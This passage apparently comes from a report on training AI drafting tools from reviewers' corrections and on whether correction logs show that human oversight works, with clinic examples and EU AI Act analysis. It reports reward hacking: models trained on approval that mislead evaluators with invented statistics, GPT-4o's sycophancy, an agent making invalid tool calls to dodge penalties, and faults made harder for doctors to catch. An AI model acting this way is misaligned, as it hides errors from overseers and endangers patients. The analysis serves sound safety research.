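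Taken literally, the assumption about γ also requires the reviewer to arrive at one exact text. When two Dartmouth clinicians answered the same message independently, their replies had little content in common, so the chance that a reviewer writes any particular wording is practically zero. Treating all replies with the same medical advice as one text is more reasonable. Even then, γ can't be higher than the chance that the reviewer catches the fault.

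Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 11.8% of the clinic's drafts are faulty and doctors catch a fifth of the faults. Even if they repair every fault they catch, about 9.4% of the final texts are still faulty. A model that imitated those texts perfectly would make errors at the same rate. Preference learning wouldn't reinforce the missed faults, because it doesn't use accepted drafts. But more than half of the clinic's corrections changed sound drafts, so most of the comparisons would reflect doctors' tastes.

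The balance equation is doubtful too. In the experiment with companies' emissions figures, most workers rejected one correct figure that looked wrong to non-specialists. If people change a right answer into a wrong one more often than the reverse, the equation implies that the wrong answer is better.

The underlying problem is that the best model is defined as the one whose drafts people edit least, whether or not the text is sound. Take two drafts for the patient with the sore knee. One wrongly recommends ibuprofen but has the list format that doctors like. If 20% of doctors notice the error and insert "not", which takes four characters, the expected edit length is 0.8 characters. The other gives the right advice in a paragraph. If 10% of doctors turn it into a list, which takes 20 characters, the expected edit length is 2 characters, so the dangerous draft is rated better.

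### Learning when most people stay silent

The methods so far treat the log as an accurate record of what users thought. ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues developed for chatbot logs, tries to infer what a missing reaction means. A user copies an answer only when both satisfied with it and inclined to act, so every answer belongs to one of four groups, depending on which of these conditions hold.

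Let *p* be the probability that the user is satisfied and *t* the probability that they are inclined to act. If the user doesn't copy the answer, the chance that they were satisfied anyway is

*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with both a conversational answer and a factual one, but 25% are inclined to act on the first and 90% on the second. These values are invented, and the last two columns show how the uncopied answers divide between the groups:

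| Group | Copied? | Uncopied conversational answers | Uncopied factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and inclined to act | Yes | – | – |
| Satisfied but passive | No | 75% | 29% |
| Dissatisfied, would have copied a good answer | No | 6% | 64% |
| Dissatisfied and passive | No | 19% | 7% |

Treating every uncopied answer as bad would be wrong three quarters of the time for the conversational answer.

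In practice, nobody knows *p* or *t*, so ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model to estimate them from the text of the question and answer. Each training step uses the current estimates to calculate how likely each uncopied answer is to belong to each group, then uses these probabilities as training targets. For the satisfaction network, the target is 1 for a copied answer and 0.75 for the uncopied conversational answer in the example. For the action network, the targets are 1 and 0.06. The next step repeats this with the improved estimates. After training, the satisfaction network serves as the reward.

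Wang and colleagues prove that this is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but that condition is hard to meet because the probabilities come from the same two networks. The method also assumes that, for a given question and answer, satisfaction and the inclination to act are independent. This assumption could fail if, for example, a user in a hurry is both harder to please and less likely to copy the answer.

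Even with unlimited data, a developer can directly estimate only the product *pt* from the log. Swapping *p* and *t* leaves the method's equations unchanged, so they don't determine which network measures satisfaction. The same ambiguity arises with a search result that always appears at rank 1. A developer could reduce it by varying something that affects only the inclination to act, such as how prominent the copy button is.

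The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets that already contained ratings. They converted the ratings to good or bad and simulated which good answers got a reaction. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 28%, 48% and 75% for the best rival method and 12%, 15% and 55% for treating silence as dislike. The researchers also used the rewards to train a language model to refuse harmful requests. It scored 93% on one safety test with ImplicitRM, 91% with the best rival and 84% with silence treated as dislike.

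These are good results, but the simulation made the chance of acting depend on whether an answer was good, not on what kind of answer it was. It therefore didn't reproduce the difference between factual answers and conversation that motivated the method.

### When silence means approval

In a review log, silence usually counts as approval, so corrections have to replace copies, just as they replaced clicks. Then *p* becomes the probability that the draft is faulty, and the accepted drafts are the ones that may or may not be faulty.

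Corrections aren't certain evidence of a bad draft either. ImplicitRM assumes that every recorded reaction is genuine, and Wang and colleagues leave accidental clicks to future work. A clinic can't ignore this problem, because doctors edit many sound drafts.

A clinic that has measured *s* and *f* with planted errors and sound drafts can calculate what each entry is worth:

P(faulty | accepted) = *e*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *c*)

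P(faulty | corrected) = *es* / *c*

Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty and doctors needlessly edit 3% of the sound ones:

| | Careful reviewers, *s* = 0.9 | Careless reviewers, *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault before review | 10% | 10% |
| After an acceptance | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| After a correction | 77% | 43% |

When a careless reviewer accepts a draft, the odds that it is sound barely change, so an unedited draft is only a weak positive example. A correction from the same reviewer is much stronger evidence about the draft's quality, even though the corrected draft was probably sound.

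### Is user feedback too noisy to learn from?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give reasons for pessimism in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. In two large collections of conversations, they studied what people write after a chatbot's answer, such as a request to label the axis of a graph. Feedback was common in long conversations, but praise was rare and sometimes misleading, as when users praised the chatbot for going along with improper requests.

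A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, then wrote two new versions of each answer that users had complained about, one taking the complaint into account and the other starting again from the question alone. A reward model, which scores answers automatically, scored the version with feedback higher in only 48% of cases when the reward model was shown the complaint, and in 19% when it wasn't.

They also trained two small models on 20,000 rewritten answers per version. The table shows the results for WildChat, one of the collections. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex ones. Higher scores are better on both.

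| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations, no feedback used | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with complaints, no feedback used | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Conversations with complaints, feedback used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback helped on the short questions and hurt on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

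*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the feedback is useful and the automatic judges are at fault. The researchers took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and put an error into each in four different ways. One error, for example, removed the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts, so the command would delete every user. A model then revised each faulty answer with and without a short message explaining the mistake.

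Because the researchers knew what the error was, they could use an AI judge to check whether the revision had fixed it. According to the paper's tables, feedback that explained the error raised the share of fixed errors from 86% to 96% for a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 49% to 81% for a small one, Qwen3-8B. Just saying that the answer was wrong raised it by 3 and 10 percentage points, respectively. In a review log, an edit is like the full explanation and a rejection is like just saying that the answer was wrong, so edits should be more useful than rejections.

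A judge that saw only the conversation and the two revisions gave different results. For the large model, it preferred the revision without feedback 38% of the time and the one with feedback 27%, and called the rest ties. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 55% of the time. It chose correctly 81% of the time with the small model's revisions, probably because their errors were easier to spot.

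AI judges also seem to have trouble with errors they can't fix themselves. Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions correctly in 88% of cases where it could fix the error unaided, and in 72% of cases where it had needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which may have appealed to the judge.

The researchers found a similar pattern with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But the check was much less reliable here. Its agreement with a human annotator was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

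This weakens the evidence from Liu and colleagues' comparison of rewritten answers, where an automatic judge may have missed real improvements. It doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' training results, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model. They showed that a correct complaint helps to repair the answer it is about, which is easier than improving answers to new questions. The feedback on their planted errors was also correct by design. For the real conversations, they first had a model remove complaints that reflected one user's wishes, which left only 48%. A developer would have to separate useful feedback from noise in this way before training.

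### Choosing what to train on

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Tencent trained a code completion model to imitate the code that programmers eventually left in place, using 50,000 examples. A language model cut each example down to what the programmer needed at that moment. The team removed code with syntax errors or passwords, and reduced the number of very short and very long examples. For every ten other examples, they included at most one where the model should suggest nothing, because more of these made the model too reluctant to suggest anything.

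Over five months of such refinements, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and it also rose among users outside the company. The share of code that came from the tool grew less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Part of the training taught the model when not to make a suggestion, which can raise the acceptance rate by itself, as the filter at JetBrains did. The team acknowledges that a programmer's final code may be a temporary compromise.

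A clinic should remove from its training data any drafts for messages that needed no reply, drafts that nobody can have read, and all planted errors. It should also filter out ungrounded edits, because in the study of hospital summaries they taught models to invent details. But it shouldn't copy Tencent's practice of removing some of the edits that a language model rates as improbable. In code, these are often large pasted blocks, but in patient messages the most improbable edit may be the one that reverses the advice about ibuprofen.

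Accepted drafts are worth keeping in the training data at a low weight. Without them, the model would learn only from messages where the draft was wrong or the doctor was particular about wording. With 9,500 acceptances and 500 corrections, a weight of 0.05 makes the acceptances count as much as 475 full-weight examples, so they no longer outweigh the corrections. Drafts that experts have judged sound in a blind audit deserve full weight.

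The clinic can also give more weight to reviewers who catch more planted errors and make fewer needless edits. Individual scores are imprecise, so it is safer to set weights by department or to pull each doctor's score towards the average. Limiting the number of entries per doctor keeps the model from applying one prolific editor's style to everyone's drafts.

The test set should come from a later period than the training data and from different patients, and should include doctors whose edits the clinic didn't use for training. Similarity to the logged final texts is a poor test, because those texts contain the faults that doctors missed. Misra and colleagues chose their training settings by how well each model predicted 200 held-out edits, and they suspect this was a poor guide to how much editing the drafts would need.

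A clinic that changes its model and its interface in the same live test won't know which one made the difference. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model trained on an AI grader's scores, with users' reactions reserved for live comparisons. In one comparison, a new model and interface changes together reduced dismissed suggestions by 10%, but this was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The amount of accepted code that users kept didn't increase. In another, the developers kept the same model but stopped showing suggestions that users had already ignored, which cut dismissals by 22%.

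The most direct test is to have experts judge drafts from the old and new models against the patients' records, without knowing which model wrote each draft. The clinic can also test the new model on messages where earlier audits found a fault. An AI judge given a description of the fault can check whether the new model repeats it, which is a narrower task than deciding which of two drafts is better.

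## What happens when a model is rewarded for not being corrected

A model can lower its correction rate by making fewer errors, or by making errors that reviewers are less likely to notice. Suppose 10% of a clinic's drafts are faulty, and its doctors catch half of the faults and needlessly edit 3% of the sound drafts. The correction rate is 7.7%. It would drop to 6.7% if the fault rate fell to 7.9%, or if the fault rate stayed at 10% and the doctors caught only 40% of the faults. A reward based on the correction rate would be the same in both cases, but the share of drafts that go out with a fault would fall from 5% to 3.9% in the first case and rise to 6% in the second.

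### How training changes the detection rate

Search engines have less of this problem. People look at rank 1 more than rank 5 whichever page is there, so training the ranking system hardly changes how likely people are to look at each rank. In review, the chance of catching a fault depends largely on the text, which training changes, so a detection rate measured on the old model's drafts may be wrong for the new model's.

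Even the simplest training can have this effect. Take the earlier example of reviewers who catch 90% of obvious faults and 10% of subtle ones, and suppose that 1,000 drafts include 100 of each. The developer discards every draft that the doctors corrected and trains a new model on the rest. If the imitation is perfect, the new model writes each kind of draft as often as it occurs among the accepted ones:

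| Per 1,000 drafts | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 | 886 |
| Obvious fault | 100 | 11 |
| Subtle fault | 100 | 103 |
| **Corrections in the log** | **124** | **47** |
| Faulty drafts accepted | 100 | 94 |

Corrections fall by 62%, but the number of faulty replies that reach patients falls by 6%. The detection rate drops from 0.5 to 0.18, even though the doctors are as careful as before and the new model has no new way of hiding an error.

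Reinforcement learning can go further because the model writes new drafts, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely, including kinds that the model rarely wrote before. If some confident phrasing makes doctors less likely to check a dose, training will tend to make the model use it more often.

### When the worse model looks better

Suppose the clinic replaces model A with model B, which was trained on the log. Doctors needlessly edit 3% of each model's sound drafts.

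| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate, *e* | 8% | 12% |
| Detection rate, *s* | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Correction rate, *c*** | **6.8%** | **5.0%** |
| Faulty drafts accepted, per 1,000 | 40 | 96 |

Model B produces 50% more faulty drafts than Model A, and doctors miss more than twice as many of them, but its correction rate is lower.

Correcting the log with an old detection rate makes the comparison worse. If the clinic measured a detection rate of *s* = 0.5 with model A and reuses it for model B, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives B a fault rate of 4.3%, about a third of the true rate.

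### Experiments with approval as the reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether this happens with real people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

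The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to solve programming problems. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it separately with two reward models, one based on ratings of such arguments and one on general chatbot ratings. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

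Then 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw output from before and after training without knowing which was which, and were paid more for correct judgments. Training barely changed how often the models were right.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs not approved, before training | After training |
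|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

The last two columns approximate a detection rate, which fell by 18 to 24 points. The drop didn't come from evaluators making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540).

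The trained models' errors were harder to spot. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and cited invented statistics that sounded plausible. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

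The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* raises serious doubts about the setup. The training software cut the stories off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model was not given the story at all. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

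The critics repeated the training with general chatbot ratings, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the other two set-ups or the human evaluation. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, especially when the feedback comes from users.

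The criticism casts doubt on how large the effect would be in ordinary training, but it also suggests when a clinic should worry. In the original experiment, the model usually couldn't know the right answer and the reward didn't depend on the story, so training could improve little besides the persuasiveness of the model's arguments. A drafting tool is in the same position if the information it receives omits the patient's kidney disease and the doctor doesn't open the chart. If the tool has the full record and the doctor checks it, giving the right advice is an easier way to avoid a correction than being persuasive.

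Errors can also become harder to detect when a model is rewarded for being right. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Five volunteers each had 20 seconds to judge whether a statement matched its image. An error was "obvious" if at least four of them judged it correctly. It was "elusive" if no more than two did, or if three did but the volunteers typically took more than 12 seconds. For example, calling a cloudy sky clear is an obvious error, while calling a boat wooden when the image doesn't show the material is an elusive one.

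Training three models to answer correctly cut their errors by 49% to 58% on the obvious items, but by only 23% to 36% on the elusive items. The models improved on both, but a larger share of their remaining errors was of the kind people miss. A detection rate measured before the training would therefore overstate the share of remaining errors that people catch.

The style of an answer can change too. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression.

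### Products trained on their users' reactions

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because several things changed at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

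OpenAI's automated tests before launch looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it liked it. But a user trial can't reveal a fault in user ratings, because it measures much the same thing. A clinic would make the same mistake if it trained a model on its doctors' corrections and then approved the new version because the doctors corrected it less.

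The problem is milder in code completion, where the suggestions may be correct but less useful. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Suppose programmers accept 60% of 10-character suggestions and 30% of 100-character ones. The short suggestions are accepted twice as often, but they provide an average of only 6 characters of code per suggestion shown, while the long ones provide 30.

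GitHub therefore also began to optimise for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then wrote overlong completions padded with comments, so the company had to penalise those. The released model had 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate, so several measures together worked better than one, though someone still had to notice what each measure was encouraging.

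A model can also learn to exploit the rule for leaving entries out of the log. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Jackson and colleagues found that the model had learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the penalty. They fixed this by counting such requests as failures. If a clinic leaves out messages for which the tool produced no usable draft, training could similarly encourage the tool to produce unusable drafts for difficult questions.

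Meta's experience led it to avoid relying on users' reactions in reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The team also built models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation, a "love" reaction, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback.

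They found these signals too easy to exploit. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and goodbyes are common, so the predictor gave flattery higher scores. Users rarely rewarded a clarifying question, even when it led to a good answer later, so the predictor scored long replies above questions. Users also reacted more positively in some kinds of conversation than in others, whatever the quality of the reply.

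Meta kept only the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs up, and used them to help choose which generated replies to train on. Nie and colleagues leave open how to use such signals in reinforcement learning.

Annotators' preferences didn't prevent over-optimisation either. For each new version, the team calculated a *win rate*, how often a reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on conversations from users but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. In its live trial, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60%, stays below 65% and treats a gap between the two rates as a warning. It kept the next three versions within these limits and engagement rose again, though a threshold based on one failure may not suit another product.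 Engagement is also Meta's own goal, and a poor measure of whether a reply is accurate.

### Can developers keep the training within bounds?

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users limit the problem, because a trick that works on a benchmark is less likely to satisfy people trying to get work done, and each trick the model finds reveals a flaw that developers can fix. This is convincing for tricks that users notice, such as when a model stops editing code, but a doctor who overlooks a fault in a draft won't report it.

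A second defence is to limit how far the new model can drift from the old one, as the β terms in the training formulas do. This limits improvement as well as harm. If the new model's drafts can differ from the old one's in at most 5% of cases, and reviewers treat identical drafts the same way, the fault rate can fall by at most 5 percentage points, and the share of drafts accepted with a fault can rise by at most 5 points. The clinic should measure drift from a fixed, audited version, because small monthly changes can add up to a large one over a year.

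Choosing among generated drafts, as Meta does, also limits how much more common any kind of draft can become. If the software generates four drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the limit is four times the original rate, so a hidden fault in 0.1% of drafts can rise to 0.4% at most. But after three rounds of training on the selected drafts, the limit is 64 times.

A drift limit is most useful for protecting a particular good habit, such as admitting failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times to solve arithmetic puzzles, varying only the random choices and basing the reward on whether it solved them. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Penalising drift only on well-formed wrong answers made this share much more consistent.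 With this penalty, the small model solved fewer puzzles and a larger one solved slightly more.

Expressing doubt in a draft probably helps reviewers catch its faults. Reviewers could therefore catch quite different shares of the faults in drafts from two versions of a tool with similar accuracy, even if the developer trained both versions with the same method.

### Testing each version again

The clinic should therefore plant new errors that are typical of each version of the model. If it tested the review of model B with model A's typical errors, doctors might still catch half of them, and the clinic would arrive at the false fault rate of 4.3% with what looked like new evidence. Planted errors also can't reveal a kind of fault that nobody has recognised yet, so each version needs a random audit as well.

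Such audits are hard to combine with rapid releases. Judging 300 drafts at 18 minutes each takes 90 hours, while Cursor can release a new version every five hours. A clinic could update its model less often, or set a fixed limit on how far the model can drift between audits.

### Penalising the faults that doctors miss

Audit results can also be part of the reward. Wen and colleagues found that models rewarded for actually being correct misled evaluators far less often when their answers were wrong. Experts can't judge every draft, but having them judge a random sample can remove the advantage a model gets from hidden faults.

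Suppose each correction carries a penalty of 1, so that a faulty draft costs the model *s* on average. That is 0.5 for model A's faults and only 0.2 for model B's. Now experts audit a random share *a* of the accepted drafts, and each fault they find carries a penalty of 1/*a*. The average penalty for a faulty draft becomes

*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × *a* × (1/*a*) = 1

The detection rate cancels out, so the average penalty for a fault is the same however well it is hidden. This is inverse propensity scoring again, with the chance of an audit in place of the chance that a searcher looks at a result.

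It has the same weakness when that chance is small. If experts audit 4% of accepted drafts, each fault they find counts 25 times as much as a correction. In 10,000 drafts from model B, they would audit about 380 and find about 38 faults, which is too few to learn much from.

The experts must also be hard to fool. If they catch 80% of the faults that doctors miss, the average penalty is 0.9 for model A's faults and 0.84 for model B's. The advantage of hiding a fault shrinks from 0.3 to 0.06, but training still favours faults that both the doctors and the experts miss.

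Pang and colleagues go further and penalise a wrong answer more heavily when fewer people had judged the item correctly. This raised accuracy on the elusive items by 5.8 to 9.7 points compared with ordinary training. In a blind test with ten participants and 100 faulty image descriptions per model, people caught 70% of the original model's errors. After the new training, they caught a larger share of the remaining errors, and caught them faster. The method needs a known right answer for every question, which a clinic has only for planted errors and audited drafts.

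### When to stop

The clearest reason to stop training is a correction rate that falls while the audited fault rate doesn't. Telling fault rates of 8% and 12% apart takes about 900 audited drafts per model, as in the earlier comparison, but the clinic can get a warning sooner by auditing only accepted drafts. About 4.3% of model A's accepted drafts are faulty, against 10.1% of model B's, and around 300 audits per model can detect that difference. The clinic would still need to audit some corrected drafts to estimate the overall fault rate.

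The clinic should set the stopping rule before it sees the results. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch because of testers' warnings even when the user trial looks favourable.

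## Using correction logs as evidence that human oversight works

A hospital that shows an auditor its log of reviewed drafts usually wants to prove that its doctors protect patients from the model's errors. The correction rate can't prove this. It could be low because the model is good or because doctors don't read the drafts, and it could be high because doctors catch every fault or because they rewrite every greeting.

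### What the correction rate can prove

The correction rate sets an upper limit on the share of drafts that the review can have improved. If doctors corrected 20 of 1,000 drafts, they removed faults from at most 20.

An auditor who also has a fault rate from a blind audit can go further. In the correction-rate equation, needless edits can only add to the total, so *c* is at least *s*·*e*. Dividing both sides by *e* gives

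*s* ≤ *c* / *e*

If experts find that 10% of drafts are faulty, and doctors corrected 2% of all drafts, then the doctors caught at most a fifth of the faulty drafts. They caught that many only if every draft they corrected was faulty. Allowing for sampling error raises this limit somewhat. If the experts found 40 faulty drafts in a sample of 400, the true fault rate could be as low as 7.4%, and the doctors could have caught up to 27% of the faulty drafts. Even that rate is hard to reconcile with a promise that a doctor checks every reply.

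A correction log combined with an audited fault rate can show that review is failing, but it can hardly ever show that review works, even when the correction rate is high. If 100 of 1,000 drafts were faulty and doctors corrected 400, all 100 faulty drafts could be among the 600 they accepted. We could be certain that the doctors had edited any faulty ones only if they had corrected more than 900 drafts, the number of sound ones. Even then, an edit may leave the fault in place, as it often did when doctors edited faulty drafts in the experiment by Biro and colleagues.

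### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The main duty falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

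A provider could meet much of Article 14 with good instructions, a warning about overreliance and a reject button. The article sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't mention testing whether reviewers catch errors. Its most concrete rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Even two reviewers may not be enough. If each wrongly confirms 80% of false matches, both will confirm 64% of them if their mistakes are independent, and up to 80% if the same faces fool them both.

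The law arguably already implies a test of effectiveness. Under Article 14, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, and a review that misses most errors does little to achieve that. A regulator or court may well adopt that reading, but the article doesn't include a method for demonstrating effectiveness.

The organisation that uses the system also has duties. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and suspend use if risks arise, according to a summary by VDE, a German engineering association.

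None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, such as hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

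The European Commission (2026) issued draft guidelines in May on which AI systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under these drafts, human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for. Whether a hospital's tool for drafting replies to patients is high-risk would therefore depend on the tool's intended purpose, even if a doctor reviews every draft.

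The amended act also provides for Commission guidelines on how to meet the requirements themselves, including Article 14, but these are still to come. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published its own non-binding guide to the article. One measure it lists is titled "Awareness. Forced error", which seems to mean introducing deliberate mistakes to keep reviewers alert.

A draft European standard might eventually make testing for automation bias routine. The version from Germany's standards body, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on awareness of the bias and on testing for it. DIN accepted public comments until 7 October 2026, so the text may still change. Companies don't have to follow such standards, but they have a strong reason to, because once the EU has formally published a standard, the law presumes that a conforming system meets the corresponding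 requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one formally published standard for high-risk AI so far, on quality management.

For now, then, neither Article 14 nor any binding guidance expressly requires proof that reviewers catch errors.

### Ticking boxes or testing people

Auditors will have to decide for themselves what to accept as evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. A checklist might ask whether reviewers have been told about their tendency to trust AI too much, whether they have had training, and whether there is a stop button. An experiment would have reviewers oversee the system for a set time and would record whether they notice its errors and override them correctly.

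A checklist is easy to use, but a team that catches 20% of faults can pass it as easily as one that catches 90%. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its way of reviewing was the best available.

They also have doubts about experiments, which take money and expertise that a small business may not have. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments when the system or the staff change. Planting errors in ordinary work removes some of these difficulties, because it tests the real reviewers and model under the real workload, and the test can run continuously.

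But testing reviewers with planted errors works only when there is a right answer. Experts will agree that a reply recommending ibuprofen to someone with kidney disease is wrong. If a hiring tool slightly underrates older applicants, however, perhaps nobody could call any single assessment faulty, even though the pattern across a thousand of them is unfair. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at the same time. A reviewer who sees one case at a time could pass every planted-error test and still never notice discrimination.

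### Lessons from prescribing alerts

Hospitals have long experience with a similar log. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination of drugs or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can follow the warning or override it, and the hospital can count the overrides.

A high override rate may look like recklessness. But many warnings are irrelevant, for example because the patient has taken the two drugs together safely for years, and then the doctor is right to override them. To find out what an override rate means, hospitals have had to get someone to judge whether the overrides were right. In this invented example, pharmacists do that for two hospitals:

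| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Warnings that doctors overrode** | **900** | **900** |
| Overrides that were wrong | 18 | 180 |
| Valid warnings that doctors followed | 90 | 90 |
| Share of valid warnings that doctors followed | 83% | 33% |

The override rate is 90% in both hospitals. Hospital A mainly has a software problem, since only 108 of its 1,000 warnings were valid, and it should switch off the useless ones. Hospital B's doctors ignore two thirds of the warnings that matter. The pharmacists could discover this by judging a random 200 of hospital B's 900 overrides. They would find about 40 wrong ones, and could conclude that between about 130 and 230 of the 900 were wrong.

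For AI drafts, the equivalent is to judge whether the acceptances were right. It also helps to break the results down by type. A doctor might be right to override nearly every warning about duplicate prescriptions and wrong to override most of those about kidneys, and the overall rate would hide the difference. The judges should see only what the doctor could have seen at the time, because people who know that a patient came to harm tend to think the danger was obvious.

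### Lessons from airport screening

Airports have a harder problem, because real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for decades without seeing one. Waiting for misses would tell the airport almost nothing about the screener's skill. Threat image projection, the test with fictional weapons described earlier, avoids this difficulty.

The results build up during normal work. Suppose a screener sees 50 projected threats in a month and catches 40. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which is too wide to justify many conclusions. After a year at the same rate, the screener has caught 480 out of 600, and the range narrows to 77% to 83%. The airport can then tell a reliable screener from a weak one and see whether someone is getting worse.

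A clinic will usually have less data. With an error planted in one of every hundred drafts, a doctor would have to review 12,000 drafts a year to be tested on even 120 errors, so most clinics will have to report results by department rather than by doctor.

The two cases also differ in what the law requires. Many countries require airports to test their screeners with projected images of threats, so a regulator can require that reviewers' performance be measured, as well as that they be present. But a similar rule for clinics would take more work to follow and leave more room for dispute, because an expert has to write and check each planted medical error, while a gun in a suitcase is wrong in any airport.

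### Is human review a real safeguard?

Defenders of human review can point to cases where it works, such as speech-recognition notes, where human checking removed most of the clinically significant errors. A doctor may also know things that no automated check could find, such as an ulcer that the patient mentioned only on the phone. Someone with the authority to refuse can also deal with a situation that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Even reviewers who catch only 20% of faulty replies keep those replies from reaching patients.

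These arguments support review by people who have the knowledge, time and power to say no, but they don't show that every organisation with a reviewer has such people. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, says in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is looking over it.

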